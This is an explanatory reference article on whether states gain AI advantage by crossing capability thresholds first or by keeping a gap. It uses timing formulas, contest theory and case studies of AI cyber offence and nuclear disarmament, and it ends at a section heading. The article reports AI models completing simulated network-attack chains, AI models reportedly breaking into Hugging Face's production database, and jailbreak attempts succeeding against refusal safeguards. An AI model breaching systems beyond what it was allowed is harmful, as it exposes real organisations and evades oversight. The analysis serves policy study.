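# Does AI advantage come from crossing a capability threshold first or from staying ahead?

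## Thresholds, gaps and the time a rival needs to catch up

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about what a state would gain by building very capable AI before its rivals do. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. Some writers expect that the first state to reach a certain level of capability will dominate the rest, even if the next state gets there a few months later. Others think a lead of a few months would be worth little, and that the leader would have to stay far ahead to gain much. The answer probably differs from one use of AI to another.

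Suppose a state's AI becomes able to break into the control systems of a rival's power grid. If the rival has not yet strengthened the grid, the attack works whether the rival's own AI is one month or five years behind. Now suppose both states use AI to plan a military campaign against each other. A slightly better planner wins a few more engagements, a far better one might win the war, and the advantage shrinks whenever the rival's planner improves. The grid attack is a *threshold advantage*, which the leader gains by reaching a certain capability level before the rival does, however small the lead. Superior planning is a *gap advantage*, which exists only while the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by a sufficient margin.

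The largest advantage under discussion is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. His definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last, while *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the state be able to hold its position indefinitely. Duration matters because a rival that arrives too late to prevent domination might still be able to end it. Many of the advantages people expect from AI are smaller than either definition requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance.

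A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its *model weights* are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a theft could erase a lead very quickly. A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The *lag* is the time a rival takes to reach a capability level after the leader reaches it. The two are at *parity* once the rival has reached the level that gave the leader its advantage.

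### One level ahead, or fifteen

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) number the capability levels of frontier AI from 1 upwards. They suggest that people who want their country to race seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N-1. The two philosophers find this far from obvious, because progress may be continuous enough that no single step confers dominance. A leader at level 30 might then dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind.

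The levels are a thought experiment, and nobody has a scale for measuring them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on historical analogy, citing Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that a state is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this reading, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the important weapons, such as drones, and a state with a better model would still need time to build them.

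Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could easily open a gap of fifteen levels, if the advantage does need one that large. Returns to more computing power and data diminish, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than following it. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce part of its ability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers some evidence for their view. It puts American AI computing infrastructure at roughly ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion against China's $9.3 billion, and finds that these resources had not produced a durable gap in capability. That finding dates from August 2025, before AI systems did much of the work of AI research, so it can't settle what happens once they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that large leads could open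 quickly if each model finds better algorithms for training the next.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues more firmly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain) has no discrete threshold that would automatically make the United States supreme if it got there a week before China. He writes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". He thinks China would probably keep its standing if its AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI.

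Delaney offers little argument for this premise, but it is hard to deny when applied to *general* ability. "Superintelligence" is a label for part of a continuum, and nothing special has to happen when a system reaches that part. Particular tasks may still have thresholds. An AI either can or cannot find a way into a given network, and that can change in a week even if its general ability rises smoothly. So Delaney can be right about superintelligence, and the power-grid example can still be a true threshold case.

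In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain what they call a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones, because a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation has not lost decisively.

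Their reason for the first condition is that "advantage is necessarily relative". If military capability rose gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects, and would have time to see what was coming and interfere with the leader's project. A state could then gain a decisive advantage only if nobody obstructed it, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely. They assume both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show that a race would be dangerous even if the racers' own premises were correct.

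The leap condition also shows how the two kinds of advantage connect. If two AI systems are one level apart, and that one step turns a modest army into an overwhelming one, then a narrow lead in AI produces a wide gap in military strength. Someone who believes that only gaps matter can therefore still fear a rival's one-step lead, if that step adds enough military strength.

### Who expects a threshold, and why

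*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts public statements by AI experts and company leaders into three groups. One group holds what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, which is that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The paper traces this doctrine to two beliefs. The first is that AI will come to do most or all AI research, after which progress will compound and any gap will widen, so that even a small lead at that moment becomes insurmountable. The second is that such AI will yield new weapons and defences that can neutralise an opponent cheaply.

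Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known holder of this view. He wrote in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amadori and colleagues also quote his claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" and a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Because that comparison assumes sole possession, it is of little use for judging a world in which a second nation develops superintelligence within months of the first.

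Aschenbrenner values a lead of a few months because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones during a rapid intelligence explosion (self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems). This is an argument about a gap, because the leader crosses a threshold in AI research and thereby gains a gap in everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could accept this reasoning and still reject the conclusion, because they doubt that so wide a gap will open. The dispute is then largely about the speed of AI progress, where the dominance doctrine rests on forecasts and arguments rather than direct observation.

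Some formal models assume a threshold without defending it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. One variable is the capability gap between the states. A separate variable, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (winning brings no special benefit) to 1 (winner takes all). The gap affects only who is likely to win, so the prize is the same whether a state wins narrowly or by years. This simplification is reasonable for a game about pausing, but because the model assumes that narrow wins are worth as much as wide ones, it can't be evidence for that claim.

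### The two kinds as functions

Let L be the leader's level and R the rival's. A threshold advantage at level N exists when

L ≥ N and R < N.

A gap advantage that needs a margin g exists when

L − R ≥ g.

With the threshold at level 30 and the margin at 15 levels, the two rules agree on some pairs and disagree on others:

| Leader's level | Rival's level | Threshold at 30 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
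| 30 | 29 | yes | no |
| 30 | 15 | yes | yes |
| 31 | 30 | no | no |
| 45 | 30 | no | yes |

Economists have studied the same two rules for decades. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1987 paper by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. In a "race", the prize goes to the first player to win a set number of battles, and in a "tug-of-war" to the first player to lead by a set number. If player A wins the first battle, B the second and A the third, A has won a race to two wins. A tug-of-war with a margin of two would continue, because A leads by only one, and could in principle go on forever.

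Deng and colleagues prove that in the tug-of-war, as one player's lead grows, the other becomes so discouraged that it almost stops trying, even when the finish line is still far away. A gap advantage can therefore grow because the player behind gives up. Applying this result to states is an analogy, since the players in the model start out equal and the one behind cannot steal from or sabotage the one in front.

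AI competition differs in an important way from a race in contest theory, where the player who reaches the target first receives the prize at that moment. A state whose AI reaches level 30 first gains only an opportunity, which it has to use before its rival reaches level 30 too.

A gap advantage depends on the difference in capability, but people usually state leads in months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of two AI powers, distinguishes the two measures. Capability in the model runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the first half of the scale takes about 15 of them. By Gan's equation, a rival following the same path three months behind would trail by about 4 percent of the scale in month 3 and by about half the scale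 in month 18. A three-month lead might therefore be too small to give a gap advantage early on but large enough later. Gan chose this scenario for illustration, so the figures are not a forecast.

Gan also leaves open how large a lead must be to be decisive. Nobody has measured this, and his results depend on it. In one set of calculations, two equally capable countries have agreed to pause, and he varies the lead that would make a secret advance decisive from zero (passing the other side's frontier is enough) to 18 months (the whole distance). At zero, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheat is decisively ahead at once. At 12 months, his example agreement can hold for about the first year.

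### Thresholds that move

The number N depends mostly on the rival, not the technology. The skill an AI needs to break into a power grid depends on how well the operators have secured it. The sensing an AI needs to find submarines depends on how quiet they are and where they patrol, and a missile shield has to stop however many warheads the other side can launch. The rival can change each of these, and so change N. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today.

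Some of these changes need no AI at all. A rival can disconnect a control system from the internet or build more missiles. Others depend on the rival's own AI, for instance when it finds and repairs flaws in the rival's software. This second route blurs the line between the two kinds of advantage, and a small extension of the functions makes it visible. Let the level that the leader needs be

N = a + kR,

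where a is a fixed part and k measures how far the rival's AI strengthens its defences. If k is 0, the rival's AI does nothing for its defences and N is a true threshold. If k is 1, every level that the rival gains raises the bar by one level, and the condition L ≥ a + R is exactly the gap rule with a margin of a. Set a to 15, and a rival at level 15 forces the leader to reach 30, which is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example. With a still at 15 and k at one half, the leader would need level 22.5 against that rival, and 25 against a rival at level 20.

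No source gives a value for k, and it surely differs between cyber defence and submarine design. The formula suggests asking, of any supposed threshold, whether the rival's progress in AI will improve the defence in question, and how soon. Software can change in days, but a submarine fleet takes years to replace, so a threshold against submarines may stay put long enough to count as fixed. A few thresholds can't move at all. If the leader has already intercepted and stored a rival's encrypted messages, the rival can use a stronger cipher for future messages but can't protect the old ones.

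Thresholds can move down as well. A rival that connects more of its army and economy to networks gives an attacker more ways in.

### A timing test

Whether a rival who arrives months later has arrived too late depends on two other durations besides the lag. *Use time* is the time the leader needs, after reaching a level, to turn it into a completed gain such as a finished attack or a fielded weapon. *Response time* is the time the rival needs, after reaching the level itself, to put effective countermeasures in place. The following test is this reference's own device and comes from none of the works above. The leader finishes before the rival can answer if

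use time < lag + response time.

The gain is lasting only if parity does not reverse it.

If the lag is 4 months and the response time is 3 months, the rival reaches the leader's level in month 4 and has working countermeasures in month 7. A leader with a use time of 2 months finishes 5 months before the countermeasures work and 2 months before the rival has the capability. If the use time is 18 months, the leader finishes 11 months too late, and would need a lag of more than 15 months to succeed.

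In the fast case, using the capability takes two months, which is less than the response time alone, so the leader would finish in time even with no lag. When a capability can be used that much faster than a rival can respond, whoever acts first succeeds, and the lead in AI matters mainly because it determines who can act first. At parity, either side could do this to the other.

To gain a lasting advantage, the leader must finish using its lead before the rival catches up, and the gains must survive after that. Suppose the leader spends its two months copying the rival's secret weapon designs. It still has the copies when the rival catches up. If it instead spends them shutting down the rival's power grid, the rival's engineers can restore the power. Gan's model contains a case of this sort. One country pauses for 36 months while the other secretly continues and overtakes it, but the country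 that paused still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, after resuming. Gan says that the overtaking matters in this calibration only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country can use it before either side reaches the top.

The lag may depend on what the leader does after reaching the level. In Gan's scenario, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier, yet it needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A leader that stops its research to exploit what it has may therefore have more time than its current lead suggests. But a leader that relies on a wide gap has less time than the test allows, because its advantage ends when the margin becomes too small, which happens before parity.

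The test also assumes that the rival needs the leader's capability to respond, which is not always true. A state under cyber attack can disconnect its machines. If it notices the attack after one month and takes two weeks to disconnect them, the leader has only a month and a half, and even the two-month attack fails. The leader's deadline is therefore set by the rival's earliest effective response, with or without AI. A rival could also use force against the AI project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains any bid for AI dominance, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

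Nuclear weapons are the most important case. Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, so that a cyber attack can't disable them, and that more speculative ways of jamming an entire arsenal would probably leave some of it working, potentially dozens of warheads. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as bringing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, which matches Katzke and Futerman's deterrence condition. A state with a second-strike force can retaliate within hours using missiles it built decades ago, however far behind its AI may be. A longer lag helps against such a state only if the leader uses the extra months to find the missiles or build something that stops them.

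## Case: a cyber attack that a rival's defences cannot stop

An attacker can use software the day it works, without building a factory or training a fleet. Use time may therefore be shorter for cyber attack than for any other military use of AI. Response time can also be short, because a defender can install a *patch* (an update that removes a flaw) within minutes once someone has written it. When both sides can act this fast, it is unclear whether a lag of a few weeks would matter.

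*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes the most ambitious version of such an attack. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American research organisation RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He warned that such AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back by cyber means. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be used. Mitre offered the idea as a possibility, in one short paragraph, and didn't estimate how likely it is, how large a lead it would require or how long the effects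 would last.

Disabling all of a rival's means of retaliation is much harder than doing serious damage. If a state blacked out half of its rival's power grid, the rival's hackers might still be able to do the same in return the next day. Those hackers might be hard to stop, since a few people in a third country could carry out the attack using access they gained years earlier. The rival would also still have its conventional and nuclear forces, unless the first strike reached the systems that command them.

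Past cyber operations have achieved far less than this. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, they have to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they can't find enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts, and to greatly expand what cyber operations can do strategically as a result. If he is right, AI will increase the number of attacks a state can run more than its confidence in their results. An attacker needs that confidence to attempt a splendid strike, because if it wrongly believes it has disabled every means of retaliation, its rival can still strike back.

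### How long the advantage lasts at each step

The attacker has to find flaws in the rival's software, get into its networks, stay there unnoticed, and cause an effect at a chosen time.

Finding a flaw is close to a pure threshold. A model either is or isn't good enough to find a particular flaw in a particular program, and once it has succeeded the attacker knows about the flaw, whatever the rival's AI can do. The advantage ends when the rival installs a patch. At parity the rival can run the same search on its own software, but two equally good searchers needn't find the same things. Let n be the number of flaws that AI of a given level could find, p the share that the attacker finds, and q the share that the defender finds and repairs. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with

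n × p × (1 − q)

usable flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds 80 percent of them. Against a rival with no such AI it has 80. Against a rival that repairs 80 percent it has 16, and the rival would need to repair about 99 percent to bring the number below one. Parity removes most of the attacker's stock in this example but still leaves it plenty of ways in. The numbers are invented, and independence is probably too kind to the attacker, since similar models will tend to find the same flaws.

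To get in, the attacker needs a usable flaw on a machine it can reach. This is a threshold too, and its height depends largely on whether the rival patches the machine or takes it offline. The attacker's advantage might last hours against a well-run cloud service and years against a water company whose equipment no longer gets updates.

Staying inside a network is different from breaking in, because a patch closes the way in without removing an intruder who has already used it. The intruder then has to hide from a defender who keeps getting better at detection. The attacker's advantage is the gap between its skill at hiding and the defender's skill at detection, and a rival that reaches parity can narrow that gap by using its new AI to search its own networks. AI may also have helped less with hiding than with breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared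 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 percent, while success at evasion rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

Sulmeyer's problem of prediction is most severe at the last step, causing the effect. Shutting down one system may be a threshold task, but a splendid strike means shutting down a great many at about the same time. How many an attacker can manage depends on the gap between its computing power and skilled labour and the defender's. The damage also fades once engineers restore the systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions a recent AI-powered hack after which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had some online services down for days. An outage like that does harm, but a rival recovers from it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI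 on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many scholars regard the effects of cyber attacks as historically small and reversible. He adds that this may understate the value of using cyber access to collect information. An attacker keeps the information it has stolen even after its rival reaches parity.

An attacker needs all four steps to work, so a rival that can't prevent the break-in may still stop the strike by finding the intruder before its planned time.

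### The 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has published some of the most detailed measurements of AI systems attacking whole networks. It uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The model begins with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates the chain would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and the score depends on how many the model reaches, so an unfinished attempt can earn partial credit.

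AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

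A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These samples are small. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 percent of the time. Both models could finish The Last Ones, but the results are weak evidence that one was better at it.

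Neither range had active defenders or the defensive tools that real networks often have, and the tests did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The tests covered moving through a network but left out most of what makes staying hidden difficult. A rival's improving AI should help the defence most in detecting intruders, so the tests reveal little about that advantage.

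### A second developer within weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 30 April the software developer Simon Willison linked to AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 on his blog, noting that AISI had found the model comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use it (Willison, 2026). By this measure the second developer was 23 days behind, but the measure is rough because companies have a model for some time before they announce it. AISI also thought that companies were gaining cyber skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any developer that builds a better general model will tend to pass the same cyber thresholds without aiming for them, and a state can't expect to be alone above a threshold for long.

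In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, the leader can handle tasks about 12 percent longer than a developer 23 days behind can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, so the true figure may have been higher, but 12 percent doesn't look like enough to produce a gap advantage. The leader gets a threshold advantage only if the difficulty of attacking the rival's network falls within that 12 percent. Any one network probably falls outside that range, but a large country has many thousands of networks, and a few would fall within it.

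If a single break-in takes a day, a leader can finish many of them in 23 days, so crossing the threshold first can be enough even with a short lead. This argument is much less convincing for a splendid strike, which would require the leader to map the rival's means of retaliation, get into all of them and confirm that nothing was missed. Nobody has measured how long that takes with AI. If it takes six months, a 23-day lead helps only if the rival needs more than five months to respond.

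If a rival reaches the same level before the leader has finished, it can repair some of its own flaws and also attack. The leader's networks are then exposed as only the rival's were before, so the leader loses its advantage even if the rival's defences have not improved. The 23 days between Anthropic and OpenAI measure a lag between two American companies. A lag between states could be longer, or shorter if the rival state can use or steal an American model.

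### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a more realistic range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a fictional research company with strict login controls, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not deliberately leave a route to the target, administrative control of the research part of the network. Reviewers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

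In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

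This is better evidence for thresholds than the earlier tests. General ability may have risen smoothly between the July model and the Astra models, but the success rate on this network rose from zero to 100% of completed runs. A rival with only the July model would have failed at an attack the leader could count on. Ten thousand runs at $168 each would cost $1.68 million, which is very little for a state. A real campaign would cost more because real networks are bigger and messier than Zero Energy, but the figure supports Sulmeyer's expectation that AI will relieve the shortage of experts.

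The test favoured the attacker in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards and a common Windows security feature were off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to incidents. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

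Some evidence comes from outside simulations. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI admitted its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases show that attackers using AI can reach real organisations, but not that a state could disable all of another state's important networks at once.

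AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models. Until it does, there is no equivalent of the 23-day figure for this harder level.

### Giving defenders the first use

A developer that reaches a dangerous level first can use its lead for defence. OpenAI has tried to do this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a level called Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

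On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The main evidence came from expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

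OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its advanced cyber abilities. It would give those abilities first to a small group of testers, then expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version trained to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, it refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one layer of protection, but if they fail 8.5 percent of the time, they would by themselves be a weak barrier against a state that can try many times.

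The designation is OpenAI's judgement about its own product, and the outside evidence is mixed. Irregular agreed that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model take over a network whose builders called it hardened. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, so a model may pass OpenAI's threshold and still be unable to breach a particular military network.

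In the timing test, a rival's response time begins when the rival reaches the leader's level. Restricted release lets defenders with access start earlier, because they can use the leader's AI to repair their systems before any attacker has equally capable AI. This works if they can find flaws, write patches and get them installed before another developer or a freely downloadable model provides the same abilities without the restrictions.

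OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, though, and an American company is unlikely to give a rival state's security services early access. The policy reduces the exposure of the United States and its allies. A rival still gets part of the benefit, because much of the world runs the same software. During one evaluation, Astra discovered two unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. Once they publish a patch, any country can install it, and no country can rely on those flaws for an attack. A government that wants a splendid strike would rather keep such discoveries secret. It can't fully do that while its companies give defenders the first use, at least where both sides depend on the same products.

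### What a rival with equal AI can repair

Defenders with access to strong models have already found many flaws to fix. The security company Palo Alto Networks tested several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and then published advisories on 26 catalogued vulnerabilities covering 75 issues. CyberScoop reports that the usual number of such vulnerabilities was fewer than five a month. ITPro reports that British officials used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to find and repair over 1,000 flaws in government computer systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of their own research platform and fixed several real problems.

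All of this suggests that a rival at parity could repair its systems much faster than before. But whether parity closes the threshold depends on the share of issues the defender repairs, q in the earlier formula, and these reports give only the number. Seventy-five repaired issues would be nearly all of them if there were 80, but less than a tenth if there were 800.

Even with AI, repair is also slow because someone has to install each patch, and some machines can't be patched. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised owners to patch exposed systems within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said when launching its 2026 annual review that AI had not created new ways to attack. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* quotes him as saying that attackers can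 now find and exploit, at scale, vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". Owners who left known problems alone for years may not fix new ones within a week, even if an AI lists them.

Industrial systems are probably the worst case. Lohn describes critical infrastructure as complex, varied and numerous, which makes it hard to defend all of it well. An AI can find a flaw in the controller of a pumping station, but the operator may have to wait for a replacement part and then for a time when the pumps can stop. In the earlier formula for a moving threshold, k (the help that a rival's own AI gives its defences) should be high for a cloud service that updates itself every day. For the pumping station, k is close to zero until someone replaces the controller, so reaching parity helps the rival little there for months or years. The operator's quickest defence is to disconnect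 the controller and send people out to run the station by hand.

A short lead can also produce an advantage that outlasts it, because patching a flaw doesn't by itself remove an attacker who is already inside. Suppose the leader gets into a power company on day 5, the rival reaches parity on day 23, and the company patches the flaw on day 30. If the company doesn't notice the intrusion until day 120, the leader has had access for 90 days after the patch and 97 days after parity. The NCSC advises owners of exposed systems to assume that intruders may already be inside if they can't patch or monitor those systems.

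It is unclear how long such access would survive against a rival with equal AI. AISI's ranges had no defenders looking for intruders, and Irregular's flat scores for evasion give some reason to doubt that it would last. A suspicious rival can also rebuild important machines from clean copies without finding the intruder first. The leader can't be sure which of its footholds still work, or whether the rival has discovered one and is quietly watching it. Such uncertain access is still very useful for spying, but it is a poor basis for a strike that must disable every means of retaliation.

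Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. He reviewed nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and identified 44 ways AI might change it. He calls the individual assessments preliminary, and they are arguments rather than measurements, but his conclusion fits the difference between the cloud service and the pumping station.

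### Why a short-lived weapon favours early use

A cyber weapon works best against a defender who doesn't know about it. Once warned, the defender can patch the flaw, disconnect the target or change the passwords, and a weapon that took months to prepare may be useless by the end of the day. Diario TI reports Haigh's view that defenders could detect AI attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. Lohn takes 48 propositions from Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis, including that cyber capabilities are transitory, that superiority is fleeting and that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons.

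Together, these claims give a leader a reason to attack early. Its stock of usable flaws shrinks whenever the rival becomes alarmed, and will shrink much faster once the rival has equal AI. A leader that expects parity in a month may conclude that its weapons will never again be as useful as they are today. Even a state that isn't aggressive could reason this way if it believes war is coming anyway and would rather fight while its weapons still work.

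The pressure is weaker if the leader can easily replace what it loses. Lohn also lists the proposition that cyber capabilities can be regenerated quickly, and a model that gets through a hardened network in 15 hours makes this more plausible. A state that can find new flaws every week has less reason to rush to use any one of them. Replacement becomes hard once the rival has repaired nearly everything that AI at the current level can find. The pressure should therefore be strongest shortly before a competent rival reaches parity, and weaker against a rival that is slow to repair its systems even when it has the AI to do so.

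Attacking also uses up access that the leader could have kept for spying, and it invites retaliation by other means. The leader may also not be ready to use the weapon. Mitre also told the senators that in military history, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security officials, reports a similar view from the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. He thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. Use time includes choosing targets, getting legal approval and coordinating with other forces, and a model that breaks into a network overnight doesn't necessarily shorten these steps. If they take longer than the lag and the rival's response time combined, the weapon will have lost much of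 its value before anyone orders its use.

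## Case: disarming a rival's nuclear forces

Of all the expected gains from AI, the ability to disarm a rival's nuclear forces is the clearest candidate for a threshold advantage. Replacing a whole nuclear arsenal is much harder than restarting power stations after a cyber attack, especially while the attacker still has hundreds of warheads and can threaten to use them. Suppose the leader's AI lets it destroy every nuclear weapon that a rival could fire back, and the leader does so in March. If the rival's AI reaches the same level in June, the rival may learn how to find the leader's submarines, but it has few weapons left to use against them. Once the strike is complete, a three-month lead is almost as useful as a thirty-year one.

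The leader still has to carry out the strike. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and never used them to disarm it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a November 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war. The opportunity ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

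*AI and ISR* explains why disarming strikes have been nearly impossible for most of the atomic age. States protect some weapons in silos buried under concrete and steel, and hide others on submarines or mobile trucks. AI most directly threatens the hidden ones. The attacker would have to find them all and destroy them at nearly the same moment as the silos, before the rival could launch. Alternatively, the attacker could try to block the rival's launch orders. Missile defences might catch a few surviving missiles, but a state would first have to build those defences on a huge scale.

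Disarming one rival may also not be enough. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable the arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. By that definition, the United States would not gain a decisive strategic advantage by disarming only China, because Russia would still have its arsenal.

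### Tracking submarines

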